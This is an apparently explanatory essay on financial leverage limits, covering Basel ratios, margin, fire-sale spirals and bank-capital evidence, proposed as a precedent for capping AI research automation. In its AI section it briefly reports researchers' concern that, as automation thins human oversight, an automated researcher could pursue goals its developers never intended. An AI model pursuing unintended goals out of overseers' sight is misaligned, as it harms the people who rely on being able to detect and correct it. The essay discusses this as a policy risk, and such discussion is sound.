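# Leverage limits in financial regulation as a precedent for limiting AI research automation

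## Leverage, the rules that limit it, and why AI research automation is compared with it

Leverage limits cap how much a bank, a fund or a private investor may borrow relative to the money it puts up itself. They restrict the borrowing that can turn a modest loss from any cause into ruin, but still allow bad loans and foolish share purchases. This indirect approach makes them a possible precedent for limiting AI research automation, in which AI companies increasingly use AI systems to do the research that produces the next AI systems. Much of the worry about this practice concerns other dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which faster research might bring sooner.

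### How borrowing magnifies a loss

Leverage is total assets divided by equity. Equity is the owner's own money, calculated as assets minus debts, and it takes losses first. *Bank regulation and supervision* (Esho, Farag and Reynolds, 2025) stresses that it does so instantly, without a manager or supervisor having to decide when.

A bank with assets of 100, financed with 96 from depositors and other lenders and 4 from shareholders, has a leverage of 25. If the assets lose 4% of their value, they are worth only the 96 that the bank owes, and the shareholders have nothing left.

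An investor who buys $10,000 of stock with $5,000 of her own money and $5,000 borrowed from her broker has a leverage of 2. If the price falls by 20%, her stock is worth $8,000 and she still owes $5,000, so her equity falls from $5,000 to $3,000, a loss of 40%.

If leverage is L and assets fall by a fraction x, the owner loses a fraction L × x of the equity, because the assets are L times as large as the equity and the debt doesn't change. Equity reaches zero when x = 1/L, which means a 4% fall for the bank and a 50% fall for the investor. Interest on the debt, which the formula leaves out, makes the loss slightly larger. Leverage multiplies gains in the same way, which is why people borrow to invest. A 20% rise in assets would have earned the investor 40%.

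Losses also raise leverage without any new borrowing. After a fall of only 2%, the bank has assets of 98 and equity of 2, so its leverage has risen from 25 to 49. To restore the old ratio, the owner has to raise new money or sell assets, and selling under pressure is one way a borrower's losses spread to others.

A high leverage ratio means a lot of borrowing in everyday speech but relatively little in bank regulation, where the Basel Committee's *LEV20 Calculation* defines the ratio as capital divided by exposure. The bank above has leverage of 25 and a leverage ratio of 4%, and a regulator who raises the required ratio is tightening the rule. The regulatory ratio shows directly how large a fall in assets the bank can absorb. A bank that holds only the international minimum of 3% capital has leverage of about 33 and, as Esho and colleagues point out, loses all of that capital when its assets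 fall by 3%.

The official leverage ratio divides capital by exposure, which are slightly broader than equity and assets. The capital is Tier 1 capital, meaning common equity plus certain hybrid instruments that can absorb losses while the bank is still running. The exposure includes derivatives and commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet, and the Basel Committee's *Leverage ratio* standard generally does not let a bank use collateral or guarantees to reduce it.

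Measured leverage also depends on which entities are counted as part of the firm. Esho and colleagues give the example of a parent bank with equity of $20 and deposits of $90, which makes $100 of loans and puts the remaining $10 into a subsidiary as equity. The subsidiary takes $90 of deposits and lends out $100. The parent alone has leverage of 5.5. Adding the equity on the two balance sheets gives $30, but this counts the $10 invested in the subsidiary twice. The group has $200 of loans and only $20 of equity, so its leverage is 10, and a $10 loss in the subsidiary would wipe out the subsidiary's equity and half of the parent's. Supervisors therefore look at the consolidated group.

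### The main kinds of limit

The bank rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up the committee at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed, and it now has members from 28 jurisdictions. Its strictest requirements apply to global systemically important banks (GSIBs), whose failure would threaten the wider financial system. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, has named these banks since 2011 (FSB, 2025, *2025 list of global systemically important banks*). The latest list has 29 (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*).

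Margin is the money an investor must put up to hold a derivative or a position financed by a lender. Initial margin is due at the purchase. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's Regulation T lets a broker lend at most half the price of an eligible stock, according to *Know What Triggers a Margin Call* by FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers. Maintenance margin applies for as long as the loan lasts, and FINRA generally requires the investor's equity to stay at or above 25% of the stock's current market value. The investor in the example would reach that minimum once her stock had fallen by a third, to about $6,667 against her debt of $5,000. Brokers may set stricter requirements. Under a 40% requirement, which FINRA mentions as a possibility, the 20% fall would already have left her equity too low and exposed her to a margin call, a demand to top up the account.

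A haircut applies the same idea to collateral. The lender counts a pledged security at less than its market price, so with a 5% haircut, a bond worth $100 supports a loan of $95. Loan-to-value limits do this for housing. Under an 80% limit, the buyer of a $500,000 house must put down at least $100,000. A fund borrowing cap limits a fund's debt to a set percentage of its assets or equity.

Unlike the other limits, risk-weighted capital depends on what the borrower owns. The bank scales each asset by its estimated riskiness, adds up the results, and compares its capital with that total. The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets the minimum for total capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets. Esho and colleagues work through a home loan of 100 Swiss francs with a risk weight of 30%. The risk-weighted rule requires 30% × 100 × 8%, or 2.40 francs of capital, while the leverage ratio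 requires 3 francs, so the bank must hold 3 francs. If the risk weight were 100%, the risk-weighted rule would require 8 francs and the leverage ratio would make no difference.

The table shows the highest leverage that each limit permits. The percentages for haircuts, funds and home loans are examples, because these limits vary widely.

| Limit | Highest leverage | Binds | Enforcer | On a breach |
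|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial margin, US stocks (50%) | 2 | Brokers, and through them their customers | FINRA and the broker, under the Federal Reserve's rule | Customer deposits the missing money, or the broker must sell assets |
| Maintenance margin, US stocks (25%) | 4 | Investors with margin accounts | The broker, under FINRA's rule | Broker may sell the investor's holdings |
| Haircut on collateral (say 5%) | 20 | Borrowers who pledge securities | The lender | Lender demands more collateral or sells what it holds |
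| Bank leverage ratio (3%) | About 33 | Banks | National bank supervisors | Supervisor intervenes; a GSIB below its extra buffer must also restrict payouts |
| Risk-weighted capital (8%) | Depends on the risk weights | Banks | National bank supervisors | Restricted payouts below the buffer; supervisor intervenes below the minimum |
| Fund borrowing cap (say half of equity) | 1.5 | Investment funds | Securities regulators | Fund must bring its borrowing back under the cap |
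| Loan-to-value limit (say 80%) | 5 | Mortgage lenders, and through them home buyers | Central banks or bank supervisors | Supervisor can penalise a lender that makes the loan anyway |

These rules differ in when they apply. Initial margin and loan-to-value limits apply only when the lender makes the loan, so a later fall in prices does not breach them. Maintenance margin and the bank ratios apply all the time, so a borrower can breach them without borrowing more if its assets lose value.

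The consequences of a breach also differ. A broker holds the collateral and is protecting its own money. FINRA warns investors that a broker may sell their securities without first issuing a margin call, choose which ones to sell, and sell enough to pay off the whole loan. Banks are treated more gently, at least at first. The Basel Committee's *LEV40 Leverage ratio requirements for global systemically important banks* requires a GSIB to hold a leverage buffer on top of the 3% minimum, equal to half of its risk-weighted surcharge. A bank with a surcharge of 1% therefore needs a leverage ratio of 3.5%. If its ratio falls just below that, it must retain 40% of its earnings instead of paying them out, and the share rises in steps to 100% as the ratio falls towards 3%. For a surcharge of 2%, which Gandel gives for HSBC and BNP Paribas on the 2026 list, the Basel requirement is 4%, equivalent to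 the leverage of 25 in the first example.

### Limiting an amplifier and banning a hazard

Regulators can ban specific products that tend to hurt banks, such as a kind of mortgage or derivative. Such bans exist, and they work when someone knows the hazard beforehand, but often nobody does. Esho and colleagues count at least 15 episodes of financial stress since the crisis of 2007–09, including a crash set off by trading algorithms, the end of the Swiss franc's peg to the euro, a pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine and a round of tariffs. They use the list to show how often such shocks happen and how poorly anyone predicts them.

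If a bank has leverage of 25, a 4% fall in the value of its assets wipes out its equity, whether the cause is a virus or a central bank's decision. A limit on leverage can therefore protect against shocks that no regulator has thought of. Regulators can write such a limit without listing possible future disasters, as long as they can measure borrowing.

A leverage limit is blunt. Two banks of the same size face the same requirement even if one holds much riskier assets, and the limit restrains borrowing that would have ended well along with borrowing that would not. It also doesn't remove any underlying hazard, since someone who buys a worthless stock entirely with her own money still loses all of it. Regulators therefore use leverage limits together with risk-weighted rules, and the Basel Committee describes the leverage ratio as a "backstop" to those rules. The ratio entered the international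 standards only with Basel III, which the Committee began to publish in December 2010, after banks had gone into the financial crisis with too much leverage.

### AI research automation as an amplifier

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces later AI systems. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide that work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They count everything from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do the whole job as automation. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) use the term for any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development. Chan and colleagues include work on safety and security in AI research, whereas Toner and colleagues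 mean work that makes AI systems more capable, including the design of better chips. A cap based on Chan and colleagues' definition would therefore hold back automated safety research too.

The argument that automation is an accelerant starts with timing. Automated research might deliver more capable models sooner, including models that are better at breaking into computer systems or helping someone develop a biological weapon, while people still build defences and write rules at human speed. Chan and colleagues argue that much depends on whether offensive capabilities arrive before the safeguards against them. Toner and colleagues add that as AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people follow it closely, which makes it harder to notice a system that is pursuing goals its developers never intended. The comparison with leverage is inferred from these accounts, and it is imperfect,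 because a loan enlarges losses that begin elsewhere, whereas an automated researcher with the wrong goals would itself be a source of harm.

Unlike L × x, the size of automation's effect is also in dispute. Participants in the workshop disagreed about whether AI progress is more likely to speed up or level off. Chan and colleagues list ways automation could reduce danger, such as better defensive tools and cheaper monitoring of AI systems. Leverage also has benefits, and regulators limit it rather than ban it.

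Can the rules that restrict an amplifier in finance, then, guide rules that would restrict this one? A rule against a hazard would bar a model from helping to design a pathogen. A rule against the amplifier would restrict how much of AI research the AI systems do, or how fast they do it, whatever the resulting models turned out to be good at. Its attraction is the one that leverage limits have, namely that nobody has to name every danger in advance. Whether it could work is another matter, and the financial record helps here because regulators have had to get through a series of separate tasks, several of which they at first got wrong:

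1. Show that the amplifier needs a limit of its own, on top of the rules against particular risks.
2. Choose what to measure.
3. Set the number, without knowing exactly where the danger begins.
4. Check whether the limit has the effect that its designers wanted.
5. Find the exposure that people have moved out of the measure's reach.
6. Time the limit so that it restrains the boom and does not deepen the crisis.
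7. Keep it in force once the memory of the last crisis has faded.

Anyone who wanted to limit AI research automation would face the same seven tasks, after first establishing that it amplifies risk at all.

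## Showing that leverage needs a limit of its own

Lenders already limit leverage without the government requiring it. Brokers ask for margin and mortgage lenders ask for a down payment to protect their own money, and borrowers have reason to be careful with theirs. If both sides knowingly accept the risks of a loan, a regulator who wants to forbid it has to explain what they have missed.

The usual argument for limiting leverage is that people overlook how borrowing affects others. When a borrower in trouble sells assets in a hurry, the price falls for everyone else who holds them, and some of those holders may then have to sell too.

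### The fire-sale loop

Suppose the bank in the earlier example, with assets of 100 and equity of 4, keeps its leverage at 25 when the price of its assets falls by 1%. Its assets are then worth 99 and its equity is 3, which supports assets of only 75 at that leverage. The bank therefore sells 24 of assets and uses the money to repay debt. In general, at a target leverage of L, losing 1 of equity reduces the assets the bank can hold by L. The price fall has already removed 1, so the bank has to sell L − 1.

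Economists call this kind of forced selling a fire sale, and it may lower the price again. As an illustration, if each unit sold lowers the price by 0.02%, the sale of 24 causes a second fall of 0.48%, which forces more sales and a third fall. The loop gain is the size of each fall divided by the size of the one before, here 0.48. If the gain stayed the same in every round, the falls would add up to 1%/(1 − 0.48), or 1.92%, almost double the original shock. At a leverage of 10, the bank sells only 9, so the gain is 0.18 and the total fall is 1.22%.

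| Leverage | Sales after a 1% price fall | First-round loop gain | Total price fall if the gain stays constant | Total price fall as the bank shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.18 | 1.22% | 1.21% |
| 25 | 24 | 0.48 | 1.92% | 1.73% |
| 51 | 50 | 1.00 | No end | 2.63% |

At a leverage of 51, the second fall is as large as the first, and with a constant gain the price would never stop falling. But a bank that has sold half its assets has less to lose from the next fall, so the gain drops from round to round. The simple formula ignores this, and the last column corrects for it. With this correction the price eventually settles, but by then the bank has shrunk to about a sixth of its original size.

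The sketch leaves out several things that would weaken the loop. Other investors may see a bargain and buy, and the bank may raise new equity or let its leverage rise for a while. Other omissions would strengthen the loop. The sketch has only one bank, but if a second identical bank holds the same assets, the two together sell 48, and the gain at a leverage of 25 is already 0.96. Buyers may also be scarcer in a panic, so that each sale moves the price further. A legal cap could itself start the loop if banks were at or near the cap when prices fell, so the timing of a cap matters.

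### Loss spirals and margin spirals

The sketch assumes that lenders let the bank keep its leverage of 25 throughout, but in a panic they may lower the limit. If they cut it to 20 after the first price fall, the bank's equity of 3 supports assets of only 60. The bank then has to sell 39 instead of 24, and the first-round gain rises to 0.78.

*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2008) models both effects. Its traders, who represent dealers and hedge funds, buy from customers who need to sell quickly and hold the asset until other buyers arrive. They borrow part of the price and cover the rest, the margin, with their own capital. The lender sets the margin so that losses will rarely exceed it, say with a probability of 1%. In a loss spiral, a falling price reduces the traders' capital, so they sell, and the price falls further. In a margin spiral, the price swing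 leads lenders to think the asset has become riskier, so they raise the margin, which can force even traders who have lost nothing to sell.

The algebra works as it does for the fire-sale loop. The effect of a one-dollar loss on the price is 1/(k − l), which expands into the series 1/k + l/k² + l²/k³ + … The first term is the effect without feedback, and each later term adds one more trip around the loop. The feedback l comes from rising margins and from losses on traders' existing holdings, and the ratio l/k corresponds to the loop gain. Because both spirals contribute to l, together they add more damage than the sum of what each would add alone. If each has a gain of 0.3, either one alone multiplies the shock by 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4, but the two together multiply it by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5.

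The price can also fall suddenly rather than gradually. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's numerical example, an asset's underlying value has just dropped from 130 to 120, and customers want to sell 30 shares. The margin at that price is about 30 per share, so traders with capital of 900 can hold roughly all the shares on offer, and the price can stay at 120. It could also settle at about 94, where margins are higher and the traders can hold fewer shares. If the traders lose 150 of their capital elsewhere, they can hold only about 25 shares at 120, so the price can no longer stay there and drops straight to the lower level, even though the asset's underlying value hasn't changed.

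The model also shows why the margins that lenders set to protect themselves can make a fall in prices worse. A lender who knew that the asset was really worth 120 would ask for less margin when it traded at 94, because the price would probably recover. A lender who sees only prices can't tell whether the asset is underpriced or has lost value, and so asks for more. Real lenders often behave like the second one. In October 1987, futures margins rose from $5,000 to $15,000 per contract. By the end of trading on October 19, 13 of the specialist units responsible for keeping trading orderly on the New York Stock Exchange had no money left to buy with. Margin calls also forced investors to sell in 2020 and 2022.

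One borrower's caution may do little to protect it, as the case of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) shows. Its managers had estimated that in severe stress, lenders would raise the haircut on top-rated commercial mortgages from 2% to 10%, which would cut maximum leverage from 50 to 10, so they negotiated loans with margins fixed for several weeks. But other firms with similar positions faced higher margins, the resulting spiral hurt LTCM too, and fourteen banks took over the fund in September 1998.

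### The leverage cycle

Margins also drift over years. The Yale economist Geanakoplos (2010) describes a leverage cycle in which people borrow too much in normal times, when asset prices are too high, and too little in a crisis, when prices are too low. In his theory, people disagree about what an asset is worth, and the margin determines how much the keenest buyers can buy. If those buyers have $20 million between them, they can hold $200 million of houses when lenders ask for 10% down, but only $100 million at 20%. When the down payment rises, the other houses have to go to people who value them less, so the price falls even if nobody has changed their mind about what houses are worth.

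After a long calm, lenders accept small down payments, and the most eager buyers bid up prices with borrowed money. Then bad news increases uncertainty, as when a first wave of foreclosures has no clear end. Nervous lenders ask for more collateral, and the most eager buyers, who borrowed the most, go bankrupt or come close to it. John Geanakoplos estimates that in 2006 buyers needed $150 billion of their own money to hold $2.5 trillion of the mortgage securities later called toxic, a leverage of about 17. In early 2009 a buyer might have had to pay nearly the whole price in cash.

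The leverage cycle doesn't require anyone to be foolish. In *Leverage Cycle Theory of Economic Crises and Booms*, Geanakoplos contrasts it with traditional explanations of booms and busts, which rely on exuberance, panic or fraud. His account also implies that a central bank can't fix the problem by changing interest rates. A family that has saved 3% of a house's price may be able to handle a slightly higher interest rate, but it can't buy the house if the lender requires 30% down, however cheap the loan. Geanakoplos concludes that "leverage must be managed directly."

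### Why borrowers ignore the cost of their own sales

These spirals justify a legal limit only if borrowers don't pay for all the damage their own selling causes. Suppose the bank in the first example were split into 100 small banks with assets of 1 each. When one of them sells, the price falls and all 100 lose about the same amount, so the seller bears only about 1% of the total loss. Each bank will therefore sensibly ignore its own effect on the price when deciding how much to borrow, and together they may borrow more than they would if they could agree on a common limit.

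Harm that reaches others through prices is a pecuniary externality, and economists don't normally worry about it. If a new bakery drives down the price of bread, the old bakers lose what the customers gain. A fire sale also benefits whoever buys at the low price, but Lorenzoni (2007), in *Inefficient Credit Booms*, shows why the gains may not make up for the losses. Borrowers can't fully commit to repay, so lenders limit how much they lend, and a firm in distress can't borrow enough to get through even when it has good uses for the money. It has to sell assets at the market price. A dollar is then worth more to the seller than to the buyer, and borrowers and lenders don't account for that difference when they agree on a loan. Jeanne and Korinek (2010) therefore address the problem with a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they do to others, as a pollution tax does.

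This does not mean that people always borrow too much. In Lorenzoni's model, they borrow less than they would if everyone kept every promise. Their borrowing can be excessive only when he takes the weakness of promises as given, as a regulator must. Dávila and Korinek (2018), in *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions*, prove that fire sales are neither necessary nor sufficient for an inefficient externality. When a price fall reduces the value of other people's collateral, and hence what they can borrow, people generally borrow too much beforehand. When a price fall merely shifts wealth between buyers and sellers who value it differently, people may borrow too much or too little. To justify a cap, a regulator therefore has to show that the effect on collateral matters in the market she wants to regulate, and pointing to a fire sale is not enough to show this.

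Regulation may improve on the margins lenders set themselves, even though those could in principle already reflect all this. *Leverage, Incomplete Markets and Pareto Improving Regulation* (Geanakoplos and Kubler, 2005) constructs an economy in which the market sets margin requirements. Apart from their effects on prices, these margins are as good as the circumstances allow. But borrowers in this economy fund long-term investments with short-term loans and sometimes default, and liquidating the investments is costly. A regulated margin can then bring about a Pareto improvement, leaving some people better off and nobody worse off. This example proves that private margins can be wrong, but it doesn't show how often they are.

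### Subsidies for debt and limited liability

In 1958 Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that in an idealised market, without taxes, subsidies or bankruptcy costs, a firm's total value does not depend on how it divides its funding between debt and equity. An argument for limiting leverage therefore has to explain why leverage matters in real markets.

Fire sales are one reason why real markets differ from the ideal one. But the theorem is more useful to supporters of a limit than to opponents, because it undermines the common complaint that equity is too expensive for banks. Suppose a bank earns 4% on its assets and pays 3% on its debt. With a leverage of 25, its shareholders earn 25 × 4% − 24 × 3%, or 28%. With a leverage of 10, they earn 13%, but they also bear much less risk and should accept a lower return. Averaged over debt and equity, the bank pays 4% for its funding in both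 cases.

If debt is cheaper for a bank, the cause must lie outside the theorem. Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), point to taxes and guarantees. Many countries let a company deduct interest, but not dividends, from its taxable profit. Depositors with government insurance and lenders who expect a rescue don't charge the bank for the full risk of its failure. Taxpayers fund these subsidies, so the bank's savings give a banker a good reason to borrow but don't give society a reason to want banks to borrow.

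Limited liability also gives shareholders a reason to gamble. Suppose the bank with assets of 100 and equity of 4 can make a bet that gains 10 or loses 12 with equal probability. On average the bet loses 1. But the shareholders gain 10 if it succeeds and lose only their 4 if it fails, an average gain of 3. The creditors or the deposit insurer cover the other 8. If the equity were 20, the shareholders would bear the whole loss and turn the bet down. If this argument is right, a leverage limit should prevent some losses as well as stop them from spreading, because owners with more of their own money at stake will choose better loans. Historical evidence can test this claim.

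### Do banks with less leverage have fewer crises?

The American mortgages behind the crisis of 2007–09 were bad loans, and someone would have lost money on them at any level of leverage. Geanakoplos, in *Managing the Leverage Cycle*, puts leverage at the heart of that crisis but grants that there were other problems. Brunnermeier and Pedersen compare the subprime losses of several hundred billion dollars, about 5% of the value of the stock market, with the more than $8 trillion that falling stock prices had cost investors by late 2008. They attribute the difference to spirals among highly leveraged institutions with short-term funding. Some of it must also reflect the recession that investors saw coming, so the comparison shows that the damage spread far beyond the bad loans, but not how much of the spread leverage caused.

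*Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2017) covers a longer period. It assembles the balance sheets of the banking systems of 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2015, with some gaps, and divides capital by total assets without adjusting for risk. The average ratio fell from around 30% in the late 19th century to between 5% and 10% after the Second World War, and has stayed in that range since, so average leverage rose from about 3 to between 10 and 20. The paper then tests whether a country's capital ratio helps to predict the start of a systemic crisis, in which a significant part of the banking system fails or the government has to rescue it.

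In the full sample, a higher capital ratio goes with a slightly higher probability of a crisis, not a lower one. When the ratio is 2 percentage points higher, the probability is 0.34 percentage points higher. Credit growth matters much more. When loans grow 2 percentage points a year faster relative to GDP, the probability of a crisis rises by 1.6 points, compared with an average probability of about 5%. Jordà and colleagues also score their statistical models on how well they distinguish years that led to a crisis from years that didn't, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the period since the Second World War, a model using only credit growth scores 0.74. Adding the capital ratio leaves it at 0.74, while adding the share of banks' debt that doesn't come from deposits raises it to 0.84.

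Riskier banks may hold more capital because their investors or supervisors insist on it, which would hide any protection that capital provides. To allow for this, Jordà and colleagues controlled for several measures of risk, used market values instead of book values, and looked at variation in capital that came from past profits. They still found no clear protective effect. Credit booms also ended in crisis about as often when banks had a lot of capital as when they had little.

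Capital did make a difference once a crisis had begun. Five years after the start of an ordinary recession, GDP per person was about 5% above its previous peak. When the recession came with a financial crisis, it was about 2% above the peak if banks had entered the recession with above-average capital, and about 4% below if they had entered with below-average capital. The banks with less capital also lent much less for several years, which probably explains part of the gap. In ordinary recessions, the capital ratio made no measurable difference to the recovery. The main pattern holds when Jordà and colleagues leave out the 2007–09 crisis.

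This is roughly the pattern an amplifier would produce. Leverage magnifies a fall in asset values but doesn't affect when the fall comes, so it should matter a lot when banks suffer large losses and very little in a recession that leaves them unharmed.

The data don't fit the theory perfectly, though. A bank with leverage of 10 survives a 5% fall in the value of its assets that destroys a bank with leverage of 25, so lower leverage should prevent at least some crises. Perhaps the shocks that start systemic crises are too large for even the better-capitalised banking systems to absorb, or perhaps the data understate the effect because they omit off-balance-sheet exposures. The leverage cycle might also lead one to expect banks' capital ratios to move before a crisis, but the data show little movement. However, Geanakoplos's theory mainly concerns the margins on particular loans and securities,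 which can become much thinner while the average bank's capital ratio stays the same.

The test gives less support to the limited-liability argument. If owners with more at stake chose safer loans, countries with better-capitalised banks should have had fewer crises, but they did not. Jordà and colleagues think it more likely that bankers and investors share an excessive optimism during a boom. In that case the bankers don't know they are gambling, and having more of their own money at risk does little to restrain them.

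The findings on recovery are also weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because countries do not set their banks' capital at random. Countries with better-capitalized banks may recover faster for other reasons, such as better government, which the statistical controls may not fully capture. Jordà and colleagues still think the case for capital rules holds, as long as nobody expects the rules to prevent crises. To prevent crises, they suggest acting more directly on credit growth and on banks' reliance on short-term funding.

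## Choosing what the limit measures

The historical ratios in *Bank Capital Redux* divide capital by total assets, without adjusting for risk. A regulator who limits leverage can do the same, or can count risky assets more heavily than safe ones. This choice determines which banks the limit restrains and how they are likely to get around it.

### Which rule binds which bank

Suppose two banks each have assets of 100 and equity of 8, so both have a leverage of 12.5. One holds only government bonds, which have a risk weight of zero, and the other holds only business loans, which have a risk weight of 100%.

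| | Bond bank | Loan bank |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets | 0 | 100 |
| Capital needed under the 3% leverage ratio | 3 | 3 |
| Capital needed under the 8% risk-weighted rule | 0 | 8 |
| Rule that binds | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted rule |
| Most assets that equity of 8 can support | 267 | 100 |

As with the Swiss home loan, the larger requirement binds. With only the risk-weighted rule, the bond bank could borrow without limit to buy bonds, even though bond prices fall when interest rates rise. The loan bank could also grow to 267 if only the leverage ratio applied, and a 3% loss on its loans would then ruin it.

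Most banks hold a mixture. If a share s of a bank's assets is in business loans and the rest is in government bonds, the risk-weighted rule requires capital of 8% × s of total assets. This equals the leverage ratio's 3% when s is 37.5%. The leverage ratio is the stricter rule below that share, and the risk-weighted rule is stricter above it. The buffers that regulators add to both rules move the crossing point. *Leverage ratio and risk-taking* (Fatouh, Giansante and Ongena, 2023) compares the leverage ratio to a floor under the risk weights. In this example, the floor is 37.5%.

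### What counts as exposure

Aiken, Hewko and colleagues (2025), in *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards*, a Federal Reserve staff memo, give the formula for large American banks:

Supplementary leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital ÷ total leverage exposure

Besides the 3% minimum, American banks must meet an older requirement, Tier 1 capital of at least 4% of average total assets, which leaves out exposures that aren't on the balance sheet. The total leverage exposure, which includes them, has four parts:

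- Loans, bonds and other ordinary assets enter at their accounting value. The bank generally can't subtract what it owes from what others owe it.
- Undrawn commitments, such as a credit line that a company hasn't used yet, enter at a fraction of their size. The bank multiplies the commitment by a conversion factor of at least 10%, so an unused line of $50 million adds at least $5 million.
- Derivatives need a formula of their own, because a new contract may have an accounting value of zero and still lead to a large loss. The bank estimates what it would cost to replace the contract today and adds an allowance for how much that cost could grow.
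- Repo, short for repurchase agreement, is a loan in which the borrower sells a bond and promises to buy it back, often the next day. A bank that lends $100 this way counts about $100, although it holds the bond as security.

For example, a bank might have Tier 1 capital of 4, ordinary assets of 80, repo loans of 12, derivative exposures of 3 and unused credit lines of 50 with a conversion factor of 10%. Its total exposure is 80 + 12 + 3 + 5, or 100, and its ratio is 4%. If customers draw their credit lines in full, the exposure rises to 145 and the ratio falls to about 2.8%, which breaches the minimum even though the bank has made no new decision to lend.

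### Why a cruder measure might work better

Unlike a measure that ignores risk, a risk-weighted measure depends on someone estimating the risk correctly, and before the crisis of 2007–09 the estimates were poor. *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017) reports that the largest European banks entered the crisis with median leverage of around 33 times their common equity, and some reached 50. A number of banks had built up this much leverage while reporting strong risk-weighted ratios.

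The best-known argument for simple rules is a Bank of England speech, *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012). A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, and Haldane and Madouros think bank regulators should look for rules of this kind. The first Basel Accord, in 1988, had five risk weights and ran to 30 pages. By Basel III, the rules ran to 616 pages, and a large bank's calculations could depend on several million estimated parameters. Banks typically estimated these from 20 to 30 years of data for credit risk, which barely covers one crisis cycle, and from less than five years for market risk.

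With so little data, a complicated model can fit noise as if it were a pattern. Haldane and Madouros show this by generating artificial asset returns from a known formula and using several models to forecast how much the returns will vary. One model has exactly the right form, and only its parameters have to be estimated. It still forecasts worse than a much simpler model until it has more than 100,000 days of data, or about 400 years.

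Haldane and Madouros then compare the two capital ratios on real banks, using a sample of about 100 from around the world, each with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. During the crisis, 37 of them failed, which here means that they went into resolution or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, the failed banks' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference significant at the 1% level. In a regression with both ratios, only the leverage ratio helps to predict failure.

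The ranking reverses among smaller banks. In a sample of about 8,500 American banks, of which 442 failed, the risk-weighted ratio predicts failure and the leverage ratio is not significant even at the 10% level. Haldane and Madouros suggest that small banks may be simple enough for risk weights to work, or that the leverage ratio may have stopped being a useful signal because American banks already had to meet one and responded by choosing riskier assets. The second explanation would be an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to manipulate it.

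To choose between these explanations, they test whether a model with many indicators of a bank's health predicts failures among the American banks better than a model with one. The model with many indicators does worse when they fit it to only 100 banks, and even with 1,000 banks it predicts less accurately than a single indicator. But that indicator is the bank's liquid assets, so the test supports simple rules in general more than it supports the leverage ratio. The test also doesn't rule out Goodhart's law. Many of the large banks outside the United States had no leverage requirement before the crisis, which may partly explain why their leverage ratios were so informative.

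Later work mostly agrees about the large banks. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), a Bank of England paper, finds that simple indicators often predicted individual failures in the crisis better than complex ones did. The successful indicators in the journal version, by Aikman and others, include leverage and the loan-to-deposit ratio. But these studies cover the same crisis, so they are not independent confirmation. The Clearing House, which represents large banks, did its own comparison of the ratios. In *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*, published in American Banker, it uses the results to argue that the leverage ratio is a flawed measure of a bank's risk.

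### Does a plain ratio encourage risk?

The main objection to a plain ratio is that it may encourage banks to take more risk, because it treats safe and risky assets alike. Take a bank with 20 in business loans, 80 in government bonds and capital of 3. The risk-weighted rule requires only 1.6 in capital, while the leverage ratio requires 3 and so is the binding limit. The bank can replace 17.5 of its bonds with loans, which pay more, and its required capital stays at 3. Under the risk-weighted rule alone, the switch would have raised the requirement by 1.4. Sweden's financial supervisor warned that a high leverage ratio requirement could make the country's banking system smaller but riskier.

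Acosta Smith and colleagues build a model of this incentive. A bank adds risky assets until the extra return on the next one equals its extra cost, which under a risk-weighted rule is

(ρ − μ) × k + c

Here k is the extra capital that the rule requires for the asset, ρ − μ is how much more equity costs the bank than deposits, and c is the cost of making the investment. When the leverage ratio binds, k is zero and the first term disappears, so the bank takes more risk. The model assumes that shareholders demand the same return however safe the bank becomes. If they accept a lower return as the bank's capital rises, as Modigliani and Miller's argument implies, ρ falls and the incentive weakens.

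Two things limit the shift. In the example, once loans reach 37.5% of assets, the risk-weighted rule binds again, so taking more risk requires more capital. The bank's owners also have more of their own money to lose. In the model, these limits are strong enough that adding a leverage ratio never makes a bank more likely to fail, and generally reduces expected losses on deposits.

Acosta Smith and colleagues then test the prediction on European banks. According to *The leverage ratio* (Smith, 2020), a summary by one of the study's authors, the data cover more than 650 banks from 2005 to 2014. The study compares banks whose ratio was below 3% with banks above that level, before and after the Basel Committee proposed the ratio in December 2009. It measures risk as risk-weighted assets divided by total assets. After the proposal, this figure rose by about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more at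 the banks below 3% than it otherwise would have. This additional rise was larger at banks further below the minimum, at about 3.4 points for a bank with a ratio of 1.5%, against 1.1 points for a bank at 2.5%. The banks below 3% also raised their leverage ratios by an additional 0.4 to 1.1 points.

To see which change mattered more, the study estimates how each one affects the odds that a bank gets into distress. The paper reports that a leverage ratio 1 percentage point higher is associated with 43–51% lower odds, though its coefficients imply a fall of about 35–40%. A risk measure 1 percentage point higher is associated with odds only 1–3.5% higher. This comparison is a little unfair, because 1 point is a large change in a ratio of 3% but a small one in a measure that can range from zero to 100% or more. It is more informative to also account for how much each measure actually changed at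 the banks.

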